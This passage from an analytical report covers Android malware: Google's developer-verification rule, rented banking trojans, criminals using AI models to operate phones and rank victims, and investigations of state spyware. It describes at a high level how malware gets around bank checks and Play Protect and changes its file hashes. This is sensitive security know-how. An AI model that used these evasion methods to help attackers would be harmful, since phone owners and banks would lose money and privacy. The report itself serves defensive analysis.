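That percentage does little to settle the argument. A few very popular apps account for a large share of installations, so the remaining 1% could include apps from thousands of small developers, as well as much of the malware. Pogorelec remarks that the number is small but matters to developers whose apps are affected.

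The campaign overstates its case in places. It says on its page that there is no way to opt out, but it also criticises the advanced flow, which is a way to opt out. It also says the flow has not been released, which was no longer true once enforcement began. But the flow runs through Google Play Services, Google's own software on the phone, so the company could tighten or withdraw it without a new version of Android. The campaign also expects the number of steps to deter almost everyone.

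Google's replies address the inconvenience better than this power. Limited accounts and the advanced flow help hobbyists, but a dissident who wants to reach thousands of people would still have to give Google a name or ask every user to go through the flow. Whether the security benefit justifies this depends partly on how easily criminals can get new identities, and neither side has published figures on that.

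### What data could show an effect

No published figures yet show whether verification reduces malware. The latest Singapore police figures end in June 2026, three months before the rule took effect. The first phase is also a poor test because it covers store apps, while the main fraud families spread almost entirely by sideloading. Even if verification works well, the number of fraud cases might barely change until the rule covers direct downloads. As of October, Google had not settled every detail of how the rule would apply to those downloads, according to Gulf Times.

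The most useful figures would be monthly infection rates in the four countries and in similar countries that did not yet have the rule. Google could also report how many banned developers return under another identity, and how many people who use the advanced flow then install malware. A rising price for verified accounts on criminal markets would also be good evidence that the rule works, since it is meant to make those accounts more expensive. There is little time to compare countries, because the rule starts to extend worldwide in January 2027.

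Singapore's figures will again be hard to interpret. Its police set up a new Cyber Command in July 2026, and the government issued stricter anti-scam rules for online platforms in August, so any improvement in the autumn could have at least three causes. The police published their last two annual briefs in late February, and neither counted malware-enabled scams separately. If the next brief resumes that count, it could give the first official figures from after 30 September.

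## Reports on criminal campaigns, from text-message fraud to rented banking malware

A criminal who only knows how to steal text messages may not be able to write the kind of dropper that now gets past Google's permission rule, but can rent one. Security companies have described this rental trade in detail, usually in reports on a single malware family. These reports help test the common claim that Android malware used to come from low-skill attackers and now comes from large-scale and targeted operations. But they are a biased sample, because each company chooses which cases to publish and most sell protection against the malware they describe.

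### Small charges on many phones

Early text-message fraud was simple. To profit from premium text messages, as the FakeInstaller family did, an attacker needed an app that could send them, a premium number that paid out and a place to offer the download. The attacker did not need to control the phone afterwards or know anything about the victim's bank. Much of the code was not new, since most of the malicious apps that Zhou and Jiang collected were other developers' legitimate apps with harmful code added.

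Text-message fraud earns little from each phone, so it needs many phones. It is also fairly easy to recognise, because it can hardly work without the text-messaging features that Drebin's model weighted most heavily in classifying FakeInstaller as malware.

Criminals still make money in small amounts from a great many phones. According to a summary in The Hacker News, the security company HUMAN described an advertising fraud called Trapdoor in May 2026. It used 455 apps, many of them everyday tools such as PDF viewers, and reached 659 million daily bid requests (offers of advertising space to advertisers). The advertisers lose the money, so the phones' owners may never notice or complain.

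### Taking over a phone

Attackers who use banking malware aim to steal much more from each victim, and it takes them more work. CERT Polska (2026), a Polish incident response team that does not sell security products, followed one infection from the victim's side. The first app carries the logo of a Polish bank, SGB, and guides the victim through installing a second, hidden app, presented as a required component. The second app then gets the victim to switch on an accessibility service, presented as a system update, and reports to the attackers' server.

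The development files of Godfather Tech, a Chinese-speaking seller on the messaging service Telegram, show the next stage most clearly. The security company CloudSEK found them in an exposed folder. IntelFusions' *Leaked files expose Android fraud kit aimed at 182 banks* (2026) reports that the folder held more than 149,000 files, 11,856 of which belonged to an Android remote access trojan, malware that poses as a useful app and lets someone else control the phone. The kit can imitate 182 banks in 56 countries and territories, along with 38 cryptocurrency and payment platforms. It is distinct from GodFather, an older banking trojan.

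The Hacker News' *Android Malware Targets 182 Banks and Uses AI to Find Victims* (2026) explains how the fraud works. The malware sends the operator a list of the apps on the phone, and the control panel compares it with a list of banks and wallets. When the victim opens a matching app, a fake page appears on top of the real one and collects the login details. The operator can also watch the screen and control the phone remotely while a black screen or a fake update notice hides the activity. The transfer then takes place in the real banking session on the victim's own phone, so a check for logins from unfamiliar devices would not flag it.

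Building and maintaining all this takes work that a thief who wants to rob accounts has good reason to leave to someone else. The Godfather Tech files include 102 templates for fake download pages, and the apps handle differences between phones from at least seven manufacturers. The kit can also search a victim's photos for bank cards and identity documents, and record video of the victim's face for banks that use face checks.

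Many of these takeovers depend on the accessibility service. The Hacker News reports that in Android 17, a setting called Advanced Protection limits that service to verified accessibility tools. This should block a major route for banking malware, but only if the owner has turned the setting on, and people who install a bank's app from a web page are probably less likely than most to have done so.

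### Renting the malware

In malware-as-a-service, one group develops malware and rents it to others, who run the campaigns and do not have to be programmers. RedWing, which the mobile security company Zimperium found in July 2026, comes in subscription tiers with guides, how-to videos and discounts for referring other customers. A Telegram bot builds an app for each buyer, and the kit can produce a fake store page with invented ratings and reviews.

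Zimperium's *Fantasy Hub* (2025) describes a similar product sold on Russian-language channels, whose buyers get instructions for setting up fake Google Play pages. A Zimperium researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2025) said the service "helps novice attackers by providing a low barrier to entry". Cyble's *SURXRAT* (2026) reports that the trojan's seller offers reseller and partner licences. Licence holders produce and distribute their own versions, while the seller keeps control of the servers.

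Oblivion, a tool that RedWing seems to derive from, cost $300 a month. The average loss in a malware-enabled scam in Singapore in 2024, excluding one very large case, was about S$14,000 (roughly US$10,000). One theft of that size would cover almost three years of rent, so the price is unlikely to deter many people.

Reaching victims can cost far more. Criminals have spent nearly $7 million on expired web domains so they can redirect visitors to scams and malware, though only part of that concerns Android. Others buy advertisements. *Mirax* (2026), by Cleafy, which sells fraud detection to banks, reports that advertisements for a rented trojan reached more than 200,000 accounts on Meta's platforms in campaigns aimed at Spanish-speaking countries. An advertisement for another trojan, StreamRat, posed as one for a television-streaming service and reached an estimated 570,950 Meta accounts in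 the European Union.

ThreatFabric analysed StreamRat but did not report how many phones it infected. A victim had to sideload the app and then grant it a series of controls. If one in a thousand people who saw the advertisement did this (an invented rate), the campaign would have infected about 570 phones.

### RatHat and its control console

RatHat, a banking trojan that Zimperium described in September 2026, barely changed between late 2025 and that month, but its developers took the web console that operators use to create the malware and control infected phones through three generations in six months. Cleafy's *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop* examined the console, which gained two-factor login, AI features and a tool for building fake download pages.

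Cleafy has traced nearly 100 separate copies of the console since April 2026 and considers this consistent with malware-as-a-service, with each customer running a copy. The console also limits the number of accounts and restricts some functions to certain users, which would make little sense if only the developers used it. But a single customer can run several copies, so there could be well under 100 customers. Nearly half of the copies were on one hosting network in Singapore.

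RatHat's console can rebuild the malware on a fixed schedule, so customers don't have to do it themselves. Each rebuilt file has a new hash, a short fingerprint that a scanner calculates from a file's exact contents, so a scanner can't recognize it by the hash of an earlier version. Criminals in the native code study by Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues often didn't change their files even that much.

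A learned detector doesn't depend on the exact file, so rebuilding alone should affect it much less. RatHat's console also packs its apps, but the permissions stay readable. If the developers had been losing many infections to learned detectors, they would probably have redesigned the malware, but they mostly improved the console. Although RatHat is only one family, its development fits the evidence that criminals rarely attack detection models directly.

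Scheduled rebuilding also helps explain Google's growing count of malicious apps. If 100 consoles each produced a new file every hour (again an invented rate), one malware family would generate about 876,000 files a year, or about 3% of the 27 million new malicious apps that Google counted outside its store in 2025.

### One codebase under six names

The trade also makes it hard to count malware families. Sellers have copied the code of a trojan called Flying Eagle and sold it under at least six names, and CloudSEK linked much of the Godfather Tech kit to it. The versions still share some of the original names in their code, although the builder lets each buyer change the app's name and icon.

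One of the six names is Fisher, which was also the developers' internal name for an early RatHat console. Another is PandaV7, and RatHat's recent consoles are called Panda Workshop and have reached version 6. Both kits connect to phones through a similar tunnel and use AI to judge how much money a victim has. RatHat and Flying Eagle could therefore be partly the same product. The names alone are weak evidence, since sellers copy each other.

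Zimperium's counts of banking malware families provide one of the few available trends. Its *2023 Mobile Banking Heists Report* (2023) counted 19 families in its research for 2022, and its *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026) counted 34 active ones in 2025. The number of developers may have grown much less, because a copied and renamed trojan can look like a new family. Zimperium may also have looked harder or changed its definition. Neither count measures attacks or victims.

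Buyers in this market have little protection. CloudSEK found notes on a hidden administrator account in the Godfather Tech kit. It also found a setup tool that seems able to collect and upload the buyer's files. The seller's folder also contained scripts that someone had used to try to break into a rival's control panel. Customers who rent malware because they can't write it probably would not find the hidden account, though an experienced programmer might.

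By July 2026 Flying Eagle's source code was circulating in criminal Telegram channels, so some people no longer had to pay for it. Hunt.io and the independent researcher NetAskari found traces of it on 170 servers.

### Malware that comes with the device

In the campaigns described so far, criminals have to persuade someone to install an app. They can avoid that by getting malware onto a device before anyone buys it. The Hacker News reports that in late October 2026 Google led the takedown of a network of more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly television set-top boxes. Google is highly confident that the manufacturer, Videostrong of Shenzhen, deliberately built in a backdoor and sold criminals access to it.

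The backdoor was in many models and brands over several years, and Google took down the control domains of more than a dozen malware families that criminals had loaded through it. Owners can't remove it themselves, and rules about sideloading do little to prevent it because the owner never chooses to install anything. Google had a stake in how it described Videostrong's motives, since it was taking legal action and loses money to advertising fraud, but the takedown is good evidence that the network was large.

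Criminals used the boxes for advertising fraud and as residential proxies, which pass other people's internet traffic through a household's connection so that it seems to come from there. Like premium text-message fraud, these schemes make a little money from each of many devices, but they require access to a manufacturer rather than skill at programming or deception.

Rented banking malware is starting to overlap with this business. Mirax gives an operator remote control of an infected phone and can also turn it into a residential proxy, so the phone may be worth something to the operator even if its owner's bank account is empty.

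### What the criminals use AI for

Several cases from 2026 show attackers using AI, but mostly to run the fraud after they have infected a phone.

| Malware | What the AI model does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RatHat, on the phone | Finds buttons on an unfamiliar screen | Operating the phone |
| RatHat, in the console | Estimates bank balances from stolen text messages | Choosing victims |
| Godfather Tech | Estimates victims' wealth from stolen text messages | Choosing victims |
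| Bazuka | Helps to pick the next victim | Choosing victims |
| PromptSpy | Helps the app avoid being closed | Staying on the phone |

The entry for Bazuka comes from Velasco (2026), in *Bazuka Malware Blasts Android With Fake Screens And AI Victim Hit List*.

Malware that taps through menus by itself needs to know where the buttons are, and their positions differ between manufacturers, languages and versions of Android. When RatHat's ordinary automation fails, it sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the place to tap. Poireault (2026), in *New 'RatHat' Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data*, summarises Zimperium's analysis and notes that the instructions to the model are in Mandarin, the main sign that the operators may be in China.

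Cleafy found nothing in its samples that uses the model to move money, but it warns that the same method could bring back automated transfers, in which malware makes a payment without a human operator. These were expensive because criminals had to program them separately for each bank. A model that can read any screen would remove most of that cost. This has not happened in the cases described here, but finding a payment button doesn't look much harder than finding a settings button.

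For now, a human operator handles the theft and has limited time, so a model that ranks victims can help the operator choose whom to rob. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator controls 1,000 phones and has time to rob 100 of the owners. Of the 1,000 owners, 100 have $5,000 each and the other 900 have $200 each. An operator who picks at random will rob about 10 of the richer owners and steal about $68,000. If the model's ranking puts 60 of the richer owners among the 100 chosen, the operator will steal $308,000, about four and a half times as much.

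A count of infected phones or blocked apps would miss that change. The change also blurs the distinction between mass and targeted crime, because the attackers infect whoever they can and then choose their targets. It is unknown how well the models estimate wealth in practice.

None of the five uses in the table makes an APK look harmless to a detector. PromptSpy comes closest, since its AI feature helps keep the app running. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, AI lets the malware adapt to almost any phone, and PromptSpy's main purpose is to give its operators remote access.

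Zimperium cites RatHat's AI and layered design as reasons why signature-based security is insufficient. RatHat's defences against analysis are separate from its AI, though. Poireault's summary mentions four anti-analysis layers and one anti-debugging layer. The AI might make the malware's taps vary more between phones, which could affect behaviour-based detectors, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

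Criminals who rely on someone else's model could also lose access to it. RatHat contacts Gemini directly from the victim's phone, using an access key stored in its settings, so Google could look for such requests and block the key, and the operators would have to get another. PromptSpy hard-codes the choice of model and the instructions, so losing access would disable the feature until the developers released a new version.

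AI might eventually matter most to the people who write malware. In July 2026 the security company Check Point described ransomware that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had generated. It runs entirely inside a web browser, on Windows and Android. Check Point called it the first documented case of a frontier model independently turning a theoretical risk of this kind into a working attack, and urged defenders to prepare before criminals use such attacks at scale. If models can reliably do a developer's work, low-skill attackers may no longer need to rent malware from developers.

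### Evading the scanner, and evading the bank

The campaign reports contain evidence of deliberate evasion, some of it clearer than anything in the long-run collections of apps. Gigabud, a banking trojan, has started to install a second app that creates a work profile, a separate space that Android normally reserves for an employer's apps. It then puts a tampered banking app inside. The security company Group-IB, which confirmed this on infected phones in Indonesia, says that a bank's malware check running in the work profile does not cover the personal space, where the trojan is.

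A thief would have little reason to go to this trouble except to avoid that check. Changes in Android or in fashion might explain other kinds of drift, but they would not explain this. Hirudo, which ThreatFabric described in October 2026, has a similar aim. It replaces banking apps with altered versions that bypass the apps' own security checks. ThreatFabric identified replacements for eight Indonesian apps.

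In both cases the criminals adapted to a defence protecting the money by working around the place where the check runs. They did not need to make a machine-learning detector misclassify an APK.

Other campaigns also act directly against Google's scanner, Play Protect. Rokarolla, which targets 217 banking and cryptocurrency apps, arrives in a dropper that pretends to be Play Protect, and one of its commands turns the real Play Protect off. Some of the Godfather Tech download pages tell visitors to ignore security warnings and put the phone in airplane mode before installing. Persuading the victim takes less effort than disguising the app, and it works however good the detection model is. IntelFusions advises people to treat any page with such instructions as hostile.

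Security companies also make strong claims about how much malware goes undetected. Zimperium, which sells an alternative to conventional security tools, says in *Android Bankers* (2026) that the malware families behind four campaigns, aimed at more than 800 apps, often have near-zero detection rates against traditional signature-based tools. It also says that many of RedWing's apps currently evade conventional tools.

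These claims seem to contradict the laboratory tests, in which Play Protect and its competitors detected about 99% or more of recent malware. Both could be true, because the laboratories test with malware they have already identified, while a new campaign may go almost undetected for its first hours or days. How much this matters depends on how long that period lasts, which the near-zero figure does not show.

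A trojan can operate for months before researchers name it. Cleafy discovered DroidBot, another rented trojan, in late October 2024 and found traces of it going back to June, according to its *DroidBot* (2024). RatHat's design was already in use at the end of 2025, about nine months before Zimperium described it. Scanners may have been blocking either trojan long before anyone wrote a report, so these intervals don't measure how long the trojans went undetected.

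### Whether low-skill attackers became customers

The reports make the malware trade look large, but most of their figures measure something other than victims.

| Case | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rafel RAT | About 120 | Separate campaigns |
| RatHat | Nearly 100 | Copies of the control console |
| Flying Eagle | 170 | Servers with matching traces |
| Godfather Tech | 1,037 | Subscribers to the seller's Telegram channel |
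| StreamRat | 570,950 | Meta accounts that saw the advertisement |
| Videostrong boxes | Over 1.3 million | Devices under criminal control |

Only the last row gives a number of compromised devices, and those are mostly television boxes. Subscribers to a Telegram channel can include competitors, researchers and people who never buy anything. The Flying Eagle count does not show that there were 170 victims, or even 170 operators. There is good evidence that many people can now get capable banking malware, but much weaker evidence about how many phones it infects.

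According to police figures from Singapore, malware-enabled scams there fell sharply in 2024 and seem to have stayed low since, while security companies kept reporting new malware rental services. The number of victims can therefore fall even when the market for malware is busy. Singapore has unusually strong measures against fraud, so its figures do not show that such crime is falling elsewhere.

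Banking malware has probably become more sophisticated on average, while the people using it have become less skilled. ThreatFabric thinks StreamRat's developers had previous experience with Android malware, and the Godfather Tech kit is clearly the work of capable programmers. But RedWing and Fantasy Hub are made for people who cannot program.

Rental lets low-skill attackers work with better tools, so it is misleading to say that skilled attackers have replaced them. It is unclear whether the renters are the same people who once sent premium text messages, because none of these reports follows individual criminals from one business to the other. The renters could just as well be newcomers, or fraudsters who used to work by phone or email.

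It is also impossible to tell from a tool alone how its users choose their victims. Check Point Research observed about 120 campaigns using Rafel RAT, another remote access trojan. Some successfully targeted high-profile organisations, including in the military sector, while others targeted a wide range of victims in many countries. The same malware can be used for ordinary theft and for espionage, although the most expensive spyware is a separate business.

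The choice of cases skews this picture toward novelty. A company is more likely to write about a trojan that uses AI or targets 182 banks than about another copy of an old text-message stealer, and journalists are more likely to repeat the story. The run of AI cases between September and November 2026 may therefore reflect attention as well as a real change. CERT Polska has less reason to look for novelty, and the infection it followed relied on a bank's logo, a dropper and a fake system update.

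Police could answer much of this from seized customer records. The RatHat console has separate accounts for its users, so police with a copy could count the customers, see how many phones each controlled and perhaps learn how much they stole.

If many campaigns share a few codebases, a learned detector trained on one customer's app should recognise many of the others, because a customer who changes only the name and icon leaves most of the app's features the same. But when a developer finds a way past a defence, every customer can get it with the next build. Arresting Flying Eagle's developer would once have ended the product, but other people already have its source code.

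## Reports on spyware aimed at chosen people

Spyware operators choose the victim first, often a journalist, an activist or an opposition politician, and then look for a way into that person's phone. Cannings, Woloz and colleagues (2017), writing for Google, call this a targeted attack and say that the attackers spend substantial effort, time and money to reach one device or very few. People who rent banking malware, by contrast, infect whoever will install it, though an AI model may later pick out the richest victims.

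In the best-documented cases, the operator seems to be a state, using either its own spyware or a company's. The best-known seller is the Israeli company NSO Group, which sells Pegasus. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on internal NSO documents made public through a lawsuit by WhatsApp and its owner, Meta. It concludes that NSO and its customers must cooperate closely and continuously to keep Pegasus working. A thief hoping to make a few thousand dollars from each phone probably couldn't afford that.

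Victims often don't knowingly install anything. SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group, lists four ways that spyware gets onto a phone: links that the victim has to open, zero-click exploits (which use a software flaw and need no action by the victim), tampering with network traffic, and physical access to the phone. Google's new rules on sideloading do little against most of these.

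### Four investigations

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the security company Lookout identified Pegasus on iPhones in August 2016. According to SC Media, Lookout then looked for an Android version because NSO had said it had one. Lookout had no sample of the code. Ruthven and Blaich explain in *Fighting Targeted Malware in the Mobile Ecosystem* that it instead searched its data for extremely rare apps and kept those it could link to the iPhone infections by account, country or behaviour. None of these apps was in an app store or on VirusTotal.

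Lookout passed its list to Google, which named the spyware Chrysaor and searched the records of Verify Apps, the scanner that became Play Protect. Cannings and colleagues report fewer than three dozen installations among 1.4 billion devices. The installations were in eleven countries, including Israel, Mexico, Kenya and Ukraine. Google believes the attackers persuaded each victim to download the app. The company disabled Chrysaor on the affected phones and warned their owners, but did not publicly name the owners.

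The second case began in February 2024, when Serbian police brought the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after a traffic stop and asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, mobile data and wi-fi were turned off, so he asked Amnesty International to examine it. Amnesty's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that someone had unlocked the phone with a tool from Cellebrite, a company that sells forensic equipment to police, and had installed spyware that nobody had described before.

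Amnesty International named the spyware NoviSpy and then examined the phones of about two dozen activists and journalists. It found evidence that someone had installed NoviSpy, or tried to, on the phones of at least four people. Technical traces suggested that the attackers had targeted dozens or even hundreds of devices. One sample connected directly to internet addresses belonging to BIA, Serbia's security agency, and Amnesty attributes the campaign to the Serbian authorities with high confidence. The government did not comment. Cellebrite said that its software does not install malware and that it was investigating.

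Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the third case, LANDFALL, while searching in August 2025 for samples of an attack on iPhones that used malicious image files. It came across images that instead carried spyware for Samsung Galaxy phones. The file names suggest that attackers sent them through WhatsApp, and the victim may not have needed to do anything for the attack to work. Unit 42 could not identify the developer or any individual victim. It inferred possible targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco from the countries where people had uploaded the images to VirusTotal.

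The best-documented case of 2026 is again from Serbia. In August, twelve people there contacted SHARE Foundation after Apple warned them of spyware attacks on their phones. SHARE's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* counts at least 14 targets, including members of the student protest movement, a member of parliament and a local councillor. Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on one iPhone, and SHARE presumes that the other eleven people with warnings were infected too.

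SHARE examined the phones of the last two of the 14 and found Android spyware on both. Police had confiscated one phone while questioning its owner, a student. The other belonged to someone whose private messages had appeared on a pro-government television channel. SHARE calls the spyware a new version of NoviSpy. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, describes it as a newly built program with similar functions, whose developers made specific efforts to avoid detection by security experts.

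| Spyware | Known Android victims | Earliest trace | Discovery | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysaor | Fewer than 36 | February 2013 | Late 2016 | Over three and a half years |
| NoviSpy | 4 | 2018 or earlier | 2024 | About six years |
| LANDFALL | None identified | July 2024 | August 2025 | 13 months |
| New Serbian spyware | 2 | 2026 | By September 2026 | Up to eight months |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the earliest traces are of different kinds. Chrysaor's is the start date of a signing certificate, which shows when a developer was preparing an app, not when the first victim received it. NoviSpy's date, from Security Affairs, also refers to its development. LANDFALL's is the date of its first upload to VirusTotal, and attackers may have used it earlier.

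These investigations started with infections on another kind of phone, changed settings, a search for different malware, and warnings from Apple. None started because a scanner flagged an app on someone's phone.

### Why learned detectors have little to work with

A learned detector needs examples. Google published the fingerprints of eight apps related to Chrysaor, and Unit 42 found six LANDFALL images. Each set is smaller than the ten examples that helped Drebin detect an unfamiliar family, and each became available only after the spyware had been in use for some time.

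Even with enough examples, a detector would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If it recognised every phone with Chrysaor and wrongly flagged only one phone in a million, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms among 1.4 billion phones and at most 35 correct ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be wrong. Many harmless apps are also rare, including those that developers are still testing, so Lookout could use rarity as a clue only because it also had the iPhone infections to compare with.

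Ruthven and Blaich turned this kind of search into a repeatable method. Every Android app carries a certificate that identifies its signer. They start with the certificates of known spyware and look at the other apps on the same phones. They ignore certificates that are common everywhere, check the apps behind the rare ones, and repeat the search from any new spyware they find. One such app led Google to a second spyware family, Lipizzan. ITPro's *Google blocks spyware from Play after Android users targeted* reports that it was in 20 apps in Google's store and had reached fewer than 100 devices. The method relies on records from a very large number of phones, which few organisations besides Google have, and on somebody finding the first sample another way.

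Some spyware also never reaches a scanner in a form the scanner can judge. LANDFALL arrived as an image, which a detector like Drebin does not read. VirusTotal's many engines did receive the images, but nobody recognised them as malicious for over a year. VirusTotal had stored them, however, so Unit 42 could find them later. Chrysaor was an ordinary APK, and Google must have had records of its installation, since it later counted the victims. But Lookout's *Pegasus for Android* (2017) reports that the app deleted itself if it did not receive its settings when it first ran, so dynamic analysis of a copy without those settings might have recorded almost nothing. When police install spyware on an unlocked phone, they can presumably dismiss any warning that appears.

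Blocking most infections also hurts a bank fraudster more than a spyware operator who wants one particular person's messages. If a scanner stops 99% of the fraudster's infections, the fraudster loses roughly 99% of the income. The spyware operator can keep trying. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time.

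Discovery, however, does more harm to a spyware developer than to a criminal who rents a trojan. A criminal who loses one copy can build another, but Google disabled Chrysaor on every phone it found infected, and a phone maker that learns of an exploit can fix the flaw for everyone. Catching a single attempt can protect many other targets, so it is worthwhile to examine phones one at a time.

### Spyware that arrives as a fake app

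Scanning is more likely to work when attackers want to reach a whole community. *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025), an advisory by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from five other countries, describes two spyware families aimed at Uyghur, Tibetan and Taiwanese groups and at civil society. Researchers have linked both to hacking groups in China, according to Cyber Security News' *NCSC Warns of MOONSHINE & BADBAZAAR Malware*.

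Both families hide inside apps that look legitimate. Cyber Daily reports that the attackers designed apps they knew would appeal to their victims, such as ones that supported their languages or covered places in Tibet. They also joined forums that the communities used and shared the apps there. The Australian agency says they aimed to infect "as many victims as possible". Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reports in *Governments identify dozens of Android apps bundled with spyware* that the governments listed dozens of such Android apps.

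This removes several obstacles to detection. There are dozens of APKs to learn from, a scanner can read them before installation, and some versions request data through ordinary permissions. Once governments have published a list, any scanner can block the apps on it without a learned model. These apps are plausibly easier to detect, but nobody has published detection rates for the two families from before the advisory. A messaging or map app also has good reasons to request contacts and location, so its permissions might not look unusual. Play Protect is usually unavailable in mainland China, where many Uyghurs and Tibetans live.

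A case from Italy shows that commercial spyware can also look like ordinary phishing. *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian digital rights association Osservatorio Nessuno, describes copies of the support pages of six Italian mobile operators, each with a button that downloaded Android spyware as an APK. Other pages imitated a hospital's medical records service and a national lottery, with a chance to win gift cards. The association links some of the servers to Robco, a previously unknown surveillance company. It does not know how many people installed the app. A lottery page seems an odd way to reach one chosen person, so whoever ran the pages may have targeted more people than spyware customers usually do.

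UltraMob's iPhone version spent about six months in Apple's App Store, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). Osservatorio Nessuno thinks the developers passed Apple's developer verification by using a company that has since closed. Google's verification rule has the same weakness, since the price of an identity hardly matters to a company that sells surveillance.

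### Updates, warnings and forensic examination

Software updates are the defence with the best evidence of working. In 2023 someone tried and failed to infect the iPhones of two Serbian activists with spyware, and researchers credited the latest version of Apple's software, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). In November 2026 the security company Sekoia described an attack through hijacked and fake websites. Opening a page in an outdated version of Chrome was enough to lose saved logins and browsing history (Sharma, 2026, *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones*). Google and the chip maker Qualcomm had already fixed both flaws, so up-to-date phones were safe.

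*Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes this campaign as large-scale and aimed mainly at Ukraine. Its operators evidently expected enough of the targets to have old software, so updates are valuable even against attackers who work for a state.

Updates can't protect against a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed. Samsung received a report of the flaw behind LANDFALL in September 2024 and fixed it in April 2025. Two of the six known images reached VirusTotal between those dates. Amnesty also argues that authorities may increasingly infect phones in their possession as better security makes remote attacks too expensive or ineffective. The new Serbian spyware requires physical access, but this only weakly supports the prediction, because Serbian authorities were already installing spyware that way in 2024, and someone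 used Pegasus remotely in Serbia as recently as January 2026.

Threat notifications, in which Apple or Google warns people that an attacker has probably targeted them, brought 12 of the 14 Serbian cases to light. These warnings can come late. Citizen Lab dated the confirmed Pegasus infection to December 2025 and January 2026, about seven months before Apple's warning. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Apple's updates had broken that exploit by then, so the warning mainly helped the student learn what had happened. Amnesty International UK reports that after Amnesty shared its findings on NoviSpy, Google removed the spyware from affected phones and warned the people it identified as targets.

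Investigators found both of the 2026 Android infections through forensic examination. An examiner collects data left on the phone, such as records of crashes and installed apps, and searches it for traces of known spyware or unexplained changes. During the NoviSpy investigation, logs on one protester's phone also revealed a previously unknown Android flaw that Cellebrite's tool had been using. Google's researchers helped identify the flaw, and the resulting fix protected millions of devices.

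But Android's logs were not designed for forensic investigation. They are incomplete, and the phone often overwrites them before anyone suspects an attack. According to CyberInsider, Ó Cearbhaill says attackers also now know about forensic methods and take more care to hide their traces.

Google has tried to fix missing records through Advanced Protection, a mode for people at high risk that has been available since June 2025. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that it turns off features attackers have used in targeted exploits and turns on optional protections. In May 2026 Google added Intrusion Logging, which it developed with Amnesty and Reporters Without Borders. If the owner turns it on, the phone keeps a daily record of events such as app installations and uploads it in encrypted form. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* says the logs are stored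 for 12 months. Only the owner can decrypt them, and the owner can then give them to an expert.

This suits a case like NoviSpy. Installing the spyware in a police station would leave a dated entry outside the phone, and an officer who switched the logging off could not erase entries already uploaded. The entries are kept for a year, much longer than the older logs, but traces of an infection from July 2024 would still have expired by the time Unit 42 found LANDFALL.

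The feature launched only on Google's Pixel phones with Android 16 or later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches Android Spyware Forensics Tool for High-Risk Users*, so few people could use it at first. The logs can also contain browsing history, so a journalist who hands them over may expose sources. No published evidence yet shows how many infections the logs have revealed. SHARE recommends Advanced Protection to Serbians at risk but does not say that it helped find the two Android infections.

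### More attacks, or more discoveries

SHARE calls the 2026 wave the largest documented in Serbia. Vicens (2026) reports in *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware* that Apple warned people in 110 countries in August 2026. When the advisory on BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE came out, a director of the British agency said digital threats against communities abroad were rising. These reports suggest growth but don't measure the number of attacks.

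Serbia's reported cases rose from four known NoviSpy victims in 2024 to 14 people targeted in 2026, but the real number could have fallen, because technical traces from 2024 pointed to dozens or hundreds of devices. More cases may also have been found in 2026 because Apple's warnings brought in twelve people who might otherwise never have had their phones checked, and because local experts already knew what NoviSpy looked like.

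Better tools and more warnings make attacks easier to see, while more careful attackers make them harder to see, so case counts could either overstate or understate any growth in attacks. I think it is probably wrong to infer real growth from those counts alone. A stronger sign of growth is that companies such as Robco keep appearing, since they presumably expect to find customers.

Targeted Android spyware has existed alongside simple fraud for most of Android's history. Chrysaor's earliest certificate dates from four months after the last malware in the original Drebin collection, when premium text-message fraud was still common. Serbia's dealings with spyware companies also go back about a decade. However, researchers could collect thousands of samples of fraud malware but almost none of targeted spyware.

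Apple and Google could clarify the trend by publishing how many people they warn each year and when they change their criteria. Those numbers would still miss many infections that police carry out with physical access to the phone, because the companies may not notice them. A forensic laboratory could track these infections by examining the phones of the same journalists and activists every year, including those who suspect nothing.
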